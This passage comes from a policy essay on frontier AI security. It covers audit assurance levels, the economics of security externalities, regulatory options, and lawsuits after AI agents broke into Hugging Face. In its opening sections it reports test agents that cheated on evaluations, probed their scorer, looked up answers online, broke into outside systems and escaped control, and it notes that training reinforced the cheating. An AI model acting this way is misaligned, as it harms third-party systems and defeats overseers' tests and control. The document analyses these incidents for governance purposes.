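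OpenAI's account puts more weight on agents looking for solutions online. The difference affects the remedy, since hiding the answers better wouldn't stop agents that already have them. One weakness of METR's finding is that the investigators had too many transcripts to read and relied heavily on AI agents to analyse them, and these agents made mistakes. The agents doing the analysis also ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind about 5% of the agents involved in the attack.

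Between July and September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four comparable incidents in which its models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet.

### Can a model have an incentive?

In Anderson's framework, some people guard the system and others attack it. In the Hugging Face case, the model was both a component of OpenAI's test system and the attacker.

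The word "incentive" fits in some ways. Training rewards a model for high scores. OpenAI found that complicated forms of cheating became more common during a training run that contributed to the research model, and training then reinforced them. Some agents also weighed risks against benefits. One dropped an experiment on the scorer because it might spoil the agent's own result for little gain.

Other agents instead ran experiments that would almost certainly make them fail their own tasks, because the results might help the group, which doesn't look much like self-interest. A fine or a bonus works on people because they expect to receive it, whereas a model's training has already shaped its habits by the time of the test. To change those habits, the developer has to retrain the model or change the task. OpenAI now rewards models in training for recognising a broken task, asking for clarification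 or stopping safely.

So it is reasonable to use the word "incentive" when predicting what a model will try, as long as nobody assumes the model will respond to penalties as an employee would. It is probably safer to design the container without relying on any theory of motive. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* takes this approach, with defences meant to block a forbidden action whether an outsider, a mistake or the model's own aims caused it.

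### Four levels of outside audit

Buyers, insurers and governments mostly can't run such tests themselves. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that independent auditors run them instead, using confidential information from the labs. It defines four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how far others can rely on an audit. Unlike RAND's security levels, AALs don't measure how strong a lab's protection is, so an AAL-4 audit could conclude with great confidence that a lab's security is very poor.

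| Level | Access and time | What the auditor can conclude | What could still escape |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | A few weeks or months; use of several versions of one system, plus some internal information | There are no glaring problems in that system | Any deliberate concealment; other systems |
| AAL-2 | Months; internal documents, sample logs and interviews across the company | The lab followed its stated practices in the areas examined | Problems outside the sample; sophisticated fraud |
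| AAL-3 | Several years; full access to all models, with continuous monitoring | There are no major undisclosed training runs or serious misstatements | Very sophisticated deception; compromised hardware |
| AAL-4 | Continuous; tamper-evident records, hardware checks and surprise inspections | The lab is keeping to agreed limits, even if it is trying to cheat | Entirely new methods of evasion |

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They very roughly estimate that an AAL-1 audit costs $300,000 to $600,000, AAL-2 costs $1 million or more, and the top two levels cost several million dollars a year. In January 2026 they thought AAL-3 might be possible by early 2027 and AAL-4 by late 2027, but only with heavy investment.

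The proposal addresses some of Anderson's complaints about the Common Criteria. Auditors would look at the whole company, because a lab might otherwise submit its safest product and leave a riskier internal model unexamined. Their findings would also expire when the system changed enough. But how much they found would depend heavily on the audit's assurance level. An AAL-1 audit of ChatGPT in June 2026 would probably have missed the conditions behind the Hugging Face break-in, which involved an internal model in an internal test. An AAL-2 audit might have caught them if the auditors had happened to sample that test.

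### Who pays the auditor?

Anderson thinks evaluation is fundamentally broken when vendors pay for it and can choose among competing evaluators. Brundage and colleagues accept that this is a danger. They want auditors to disclose their financial ties, standard contracts that stop labs from shopping for a lenient auditor, and waiting periods for people who move between labs and audit firms. Auditors would also need a diverse set of clients at AAL-2, and someone other than the lab would have to pay them at AAL-3. A separate body would audit the auditors and could revoke their accreditation.

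These are sensible safeguards, but the strictest payment rule starts at a level that didn't yet exist when the rule was proposed. Until that level exists, a lab can still pay its own auditor. The power to revoke accreditation will also need to be used regularly, given what happened with the European laboratories' licences.

Many of the people recommending audits could gain from them. *Frontier AI Auditing* has several authors who work for organisations that test or assess AI, including METR and Apollo Research. Gekker and colleagues surveyed experts, who ranked audit protocols seventh in importance. Some of the survey's authors work for Irregular and could also benefit from that result.

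Payment isn't the only source of pressure. METR took no fee for the Hugging Face investigation, though it used about $400,000 of free credits to run OpenAI's models. OpenAI set the scope and could remove confidential information from the report. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) noted that the review covered only a narrow period. The review also excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards and its planned fixes, which an outsider would most need to know about before relying on them. METR stands by its conclusions but acknowledges that its work depends on good relations with AI companies and that this affected some judgements in drafting and editing.

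METR has called for fuller investigations of such incidents. They would examine whether particular training runs caused the behaviour and whether the developer's fixes would address the cause, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. METR expects such an investigation to take weeks or months, but it had only six days on OpenAI's premises for this one.

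## Who has reason to make the protections work, and how can rules change that?

An audit can find weak protections, but somebody still has to want to fix them. In many of the security failures Anderson studied, the people guarding a system weren't the ones who suffered when it failed. Anderson compares network insecurity to air pollution in *Economics* (2020), another chapter of *Security Engineering*. Someone who connects a badly protected machine to the internet bears only part of the harm, and more careful people bear some of the rest. Economists call this kind of side effect an externality.

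A race to dominate a market makes the problem worse. Anderson's example is Microsoft, which in the 1990s had good commercial reasons to neglect security until it had won the race to supply the world's main operating system. The winner stood to make a vast fortune, so shipping early mattered more than shipping something secure. Strict security would also have annoyed the outside programmers whose software made Windows worth buying. In 2003, with customers complaining, Bill Gates halted development until every engineer had taken a course in secure coding. Even then, some of the new protection benefited people other than users. The security researcher Peter Gutmann pointed out that Microsoft put much more effort into protecting premium video than users' credit card numbers.

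AI labs are in a race too. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, a RAND study by Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025), argues that a lab may see security as a cost that slows it down, especially if it thinks its rivals aren't spending on it. The study also gives the opposing argument, that labs already want to protect their intellectual property and reputations, and the largest have plenty of money and expertise. Both can be true, because a lab has some reason to guard its weights but not necessarily enough.

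### A worked example

As an invented example, suppose a security control costs $400 million and cuts the chance of a catastrophic theft of model weights by 5 percentage points. The theft would cost the lab $2 billion and everyone else $18 billion. The control would reduce the lab's expected losses by only $100 million, which is less than it costs, but would reduce total expected losses by $1 billion.

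On average, the control saves the lab 5% of $2 billion, or $100 million. That is less than the control costs, so a lab that counts only its own losses won't buy it. The control saves society as a whole 5% of $20 billion, or $1 billion, which is two and a half times its price. It is worth buying for society if it cuts the chance of theft by more than 2 percentage points, but for the lab only if the cut is more than 20 points.

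A law could close the gap by making a theft more expensive for the lab. The control pays for itself once the lab expects a theft to cost it $8 billion, because 5% of $8 billion is $400 million. The lab would already lose $2 billion, so a $6 billion penalty would be enough. The incentive also depends on assurance, because if the authorities find out about only half of all thefts, the penalty has to be $12 billion to have the same average effect.

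Large penalties have other problems. A lab with $5 billion can't pay a $12 billion penalty, so it has no reason to fear the last $7 billion. The lab could also reduce the penalty it expects to pay by monitoring less. If that cut the chance of detection from a half to a quarter, the expected penalty would halve.

The alternative is to fine the lab for not having the control, whether or not anything is stolen. The control costs $300 million more than it is worth to the lab, so a fine of that size is enough if inspectors always notice that it is missing, and $3 billion is enough if they notice one time in ten. These fines are easier to collect, but inspectors have to know which control the lab should have. A penalty for theft leaves that choice to the lab, which probably knows more about its own systems.

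Insurance only passes on liability that the law has already created, so it helps less than it might seem to. An insurer that covers only the lab's own $2 billion loss should cut the premium by about $100 million if the lab installs the control, which leaves the lab $300 million short again. If the law made the lab liable for everyone's losses, the premium for full cover would fall by $1 billion. Insurance does help with labs that can't pay for the losses they cause, because they pay premiums in advance.

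The example also leaves out other labs. Anderson retells a story by the economist Jack Hirshleifer about an island where each family maintains its own stretch of the flood wall, so everyone's safety depends on the laziest family. If several labs have similar models, a thief can go to the least protected one, so a careful lab's $400 million may achieve very little. This is a good argument for rules that cover every lab with a dangerous model.

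### What other industries did

Mitch and colleagues looked at how American industries such as nuclear power, chemicals, electricity and health care enforce security standards. They count seven compliance regimes, though one of their tables lists eight. In most of these industries, the overseers had concluded that market forces alone wouldn't produce adequate security. The regimes for government contractors had a different purpose, which was to protect the government's own data. All of them had four elements:

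- **Leadership and institutional capacity:** a body with the legal power, staff and expertise to run the regime
- **Security requirements:** what firms must do or achieve
- **Compliance verification:** audits, reports and other checks
- **Enforcement:** fines, loss of benefits such as government contracts, or public disclosure

The electricity industry first tried reliability standards without legal force. After a 1965 blackout cut off more than 30 million people in Canada and the north-eastern United States, the industry created a body, now called NERC, to run these voluntary standards. Some companies didn't fully follow them, and NERC asked for stronger powers. In 2005, two years after the grid's largest blackout, Congress let it penalise companies that broke the rules.

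Legal power isn't much use without people to exercise it. The office that enforces America's health privacy law lost 30% of its investigators between 2010 and 2023, and at one point had only 60, while complaints and incidents rose substantially. In the chemical industry, the agency in charge can no longer enforce the standards at all, because the law behind them expired in 2023.

Verification can fail too. Companies that handle payment cards have to scan their systems for weaknesses, but independent researchers found that some of the scanners missed known weaknesses, so companies with serious security holes sometimes got certificates. Anderson's distinction between compliance and assurance applies here again, because these companies had complied with a check that provided little evidence that their systems were secure.

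### Four options for AI

Mitch and colleagues use these cases to outline four approaches to AI security. The ratings below are theirs, except in the last column. They rated how well each option minimises the burden, and the column shows the size of the burden instead.

| Option | Who it covers | Security achieved | Likely compliance | Burden on industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government-enforced standards | All developers of high-risk models | High | High | High |
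| Authorisation for federal use | Developers that want federal business | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Industry-led certification | Developers that choose to join | Medium-low | Medium-low | Low |
| Self-regulation with government help | Developers that choose to cooperate | Low | Low | Low |

The ratings are judgements rather than measurements. Little public data exists on how secure firms are under each regime, so the researchers couldn't say which kind works best. They also interviewed relatively few current employees of AI labs.

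Only the first option can compel an unwilling lab. It would need a new law and a new Commerce Department institute that could inspect labs, have government hackers test them and suspend their operations. The second option offers federal contracts as a reward. In the worked example, a lab would buy the control if the contracts it won by doing so brought at least $300 million in profit, but a lab with enough other customers could ignore the offer. An industry body would understand the practical constraints better than a government would, but it might set weak standards in order to attract members.

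The fourth option is more useful than its ratings suggest, because some protections are hard for a lab to buy. The government could share intelligence about foreign hackers, vet employees and test a lab's defences. This might help a willing lab get more protection for its money, but it doesn't give a reluctant lab a reason to spend $400 million.

### Standards, incentives and evidence

Miles Brundage, who was lead author on *Frontier AI Auditing*, has a shorter framework. In *Standards, Incentives, and Evidence*, he argues that governing frontier AI requires standards for safety and security, incentives for the leading developers to follow them, and evidence that they do.

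His preferred incentive is a federal law that fines violators and rewards companies for reporting their mistakes honestly, which would address the monitoring problem described above. He also wants private pressure from insurers, investors and corporate customers, partly because the industry would find it harder to capture several independent sources of pressure than one, though he isn't convinced that cyber insurance has been a great success.

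Brundage would gather evidence by combining company disclosures, outside assessments and protection for whistleblowers. If employees can safely report serious violations and nobody does, outsiders have some reason to believe there aren't any. That inference seems weaker for problems that employees haven't noticed.

Both frameworks overlap with Anderson's. Neither uses his terms, so the mapping below is an interpretation.

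| Anderson | Mitch and colleagues | Brundage |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | Security requirements, when they state an outcome | Standards |
| Mechanism | Security requirements, when they prescribe a control | Left out of the triad |
| Assurance | Compliance verification | Evidence |
| Incentive | Enforcement, including the loss of benefits | Incentives |
| No direct equivalent | Leadership and institutional capacity | No direct equivalent |

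Brundage acknowledges that his triad leaves out technical solutions. This matters for SL5, the highest of RAND's security levels, because standards, fines and auditors can't get a lab to install a chip feature that doesn't exist yet. Anderson wrote about regulators at length, but his framework's four parts don't include a body with enough staff and legal power to enforce rules. His "incentive" covers attackers, whereas the other two frameworks concentrate on developers.

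### The rules in Europe and California

Brundage illustrates his triad with the European Union's AI Act. The incentive is a fine linked to a company's income, and the standards come from a code of practice. When he wrote, people were still debating the evidence, including the role of outside assessors.

The Act, passed in 2024, requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to give them an "adequate" level of cybersecurity. That is too vague to be a policy in Anderson's sense because it doesn't specify which attackers must fail, so the detail is left largely to the voluntary code. Under the Act's original timetable, the European Commission could fine these developers from August 2026, by up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover, or $1.5 billion for a lab with a turnover of $50 billion. In the worked example, the maximum fine is enough to make the lab buy the control if there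 is at least a one-in-five chance that the Commission would notice it was missing and impose that fine.

California's SB 53 has much smaller penalties. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2025), the law took effect on 1 January 2026 and requires large frontier developers to write, publish and follow their own safety frameworks. *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15* (Public.law) sets a penalty of up to $1 million per violation for a company that breaks its own framework, and only the state's Attorney General can sue for it. In the worked example, the lab would need to expect about 300 such penalties before it bought the control. The number of penalties would depend largely on how a court counted violations.

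The policy part is weak as well, because each company writes its own. Nolan (2026) reported in February that a watchdog group, the Midas Project, had accused OpenAI of breaking the law when it released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied. The group's founder, Tyler Johnston, told Fortune (2026) that the law requires little, since a company basically has to adopt a plan of its choice and be honest about it, and can change the plan as needed. Such a law also gives companies a reason to promise less, because it is harder to catch a company breaking a vague plan than a precise one.

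SB 53 does more for assurance. According to the National Law Review, developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are at risk, and large developers must send summaries of the risks from their internal models every three months. Those summaries are useful because the Hugging Face break-in involved an unreleased model. The law also protects whistleblowers. The public will learn less. The state's annual incident reports start only in 2027 and will be anonymised and aggregated, according to the law firm ZwillGen, so outsiders won't be able to use them to compare labs.

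### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on the state's unfair competition law and on public nuisance, an old legal doctrine about harm to the community. In an argument close to Anderson's, Bonta writes that people who use internet-connected computers shouldn't have to "bear the cost of protecting themselves" from AI companies' unsafe experiments.

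Bonta accuses OpenAI of putting growth ahead of safety and misleading the public about its safeguards. He wants a judge to order changes and make the company give up any profits from its risky practices (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). Confiscating profits deters companies only if they usually get caught. In the worked example, a lab that skips the control saves $400 million. If it had to give that back half the time, it would still gain $100 million on average, after accounting for its own higher risk of theft.

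Detection is also central to the dispute. Bonta alleges that OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but refused to give detailed information about all the incidents it knew of. OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the company had published detailed reports and would keep working with the state. He also said the suit appeared to single out OpenAI over a problem that every major lab has identified.

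His point is reasonable, since models from other labs have also broken into outside systems. Four days earlier, several advocacy groups had sued five AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) asks for court orders rather than damages. SB 53 doesn't let private groups sue over violations, so the groups sued under the older Unfair Competition Law. Neither case had produced a ruling by early December, and it isn't clear how well laws written for ordinary businesses will fit AI companies.

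### Amodei's proposals and the charge of capture

Anthropic's chief executive has also asked for tougher rules. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposes federal legislation based on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded inside labs, speed limits on AI systems that improve themselves, and control over the general pace of development. He rejects a complete pause, mainly because authoritarian states might get ahead.

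Embedded evaluators, with access similar to an employee's, would improve assurance because they could notice problems that a yearly audit would miss. A speed limit that applied to everyone would change incentives by reducing the commercial cost of being careful. Amodei thinks competition can sometimes help too. He writes that job candidates often choose Anthropic for its responsible practices, and that rivals become more interested in those practices when candidates tell them so. That may work for practices that applicants can see, but it seems less likely to work for how a lab guards its weights, because the lab has good reason to keep those details secret.

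Axios reported in December 2026 that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, had called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes the rules, or the regulator, to suit itself. A leading lab could gain from rules that it can afford to follow but its smaller rivals can't. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) had raised a related objection to an earlier essay by Amodei. He agreed that a commercial race is dangerous, but pointed out that Anthropic was winning it and questioned whether the industry should police itself.

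The critics' best evidence is a draft bill that Anthropic gave to lawmakers and that leaked in October. Hashim (2026, *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*) called it much weaker than a rival proposal, the FRONTIER Act, and argued that the draft might make it legally harder to stop the release of a dangerous model. Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, replied that the draft put the company's published ideas into legal language and didn't include everything the company wanted. Mowshowitz (2026, *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*) objected that people who circulate a bill are asking for what is in it. According to Stanciuc (2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*), Anthropic said it would revise the draft.

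Amodei's motives are hard to judge from outside, because a sincere safety advocate and a self-interested market leader might both ask for rules that bind everyone. More useful questions are who would write the detailed standards, who would choose the evaluators and whether the rules would ever stop Anthropic from doing something profitable. Congress may soon have to answer them. Federal legislation had largely stalled, but Democrats were due to take control of both houses in January 2027 (Stanton, 2026, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*).

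### The case for lighter rules

Security is largely a fixed cost, so it burdens small firms more. A $400 million control costs 1% of annual revenue at a lab that takes in $40 billion, but 40% at one that takes in $1 billion. Mitch and colleagues warn that strict standards could keep small companies out of the market, and could slow even rich ones while competitors in China face no such rules. Anderson argues that industries with high fixed costs and low marginal costs already tend to end up with a few dominant firms. Strict rules could leave control of the most capable models with even fewer companies.

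Giving the government more power also has risks, because agencies have their own incentives. Anderson cites a study by Tyler Moore, Allan Friedman and Ariel Procaccia of an agency that, like the NSA, both defends computers and attacks them. The three researchers concluded that if the agency could ignore the harm to everyone else, it would stockpile software flaws for its own use rather than have them fixed. A government that tests AI labs' defences might face a similar temptation.

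These are good reasons to keep the rules narrow. Mitch and colleagues recommend matching requirements to a firm's risk and its capacity to comply, but the two can conflict. A startup should have few obligations if its models can't do much harm, but more if it has a very dangerous model, because the harm from a theft doesn't depend on the company's size. If the startup can't afford to protect the model, the government could subsidise the protection or require the company to keep the model in a better-defended data centre run by someone else.
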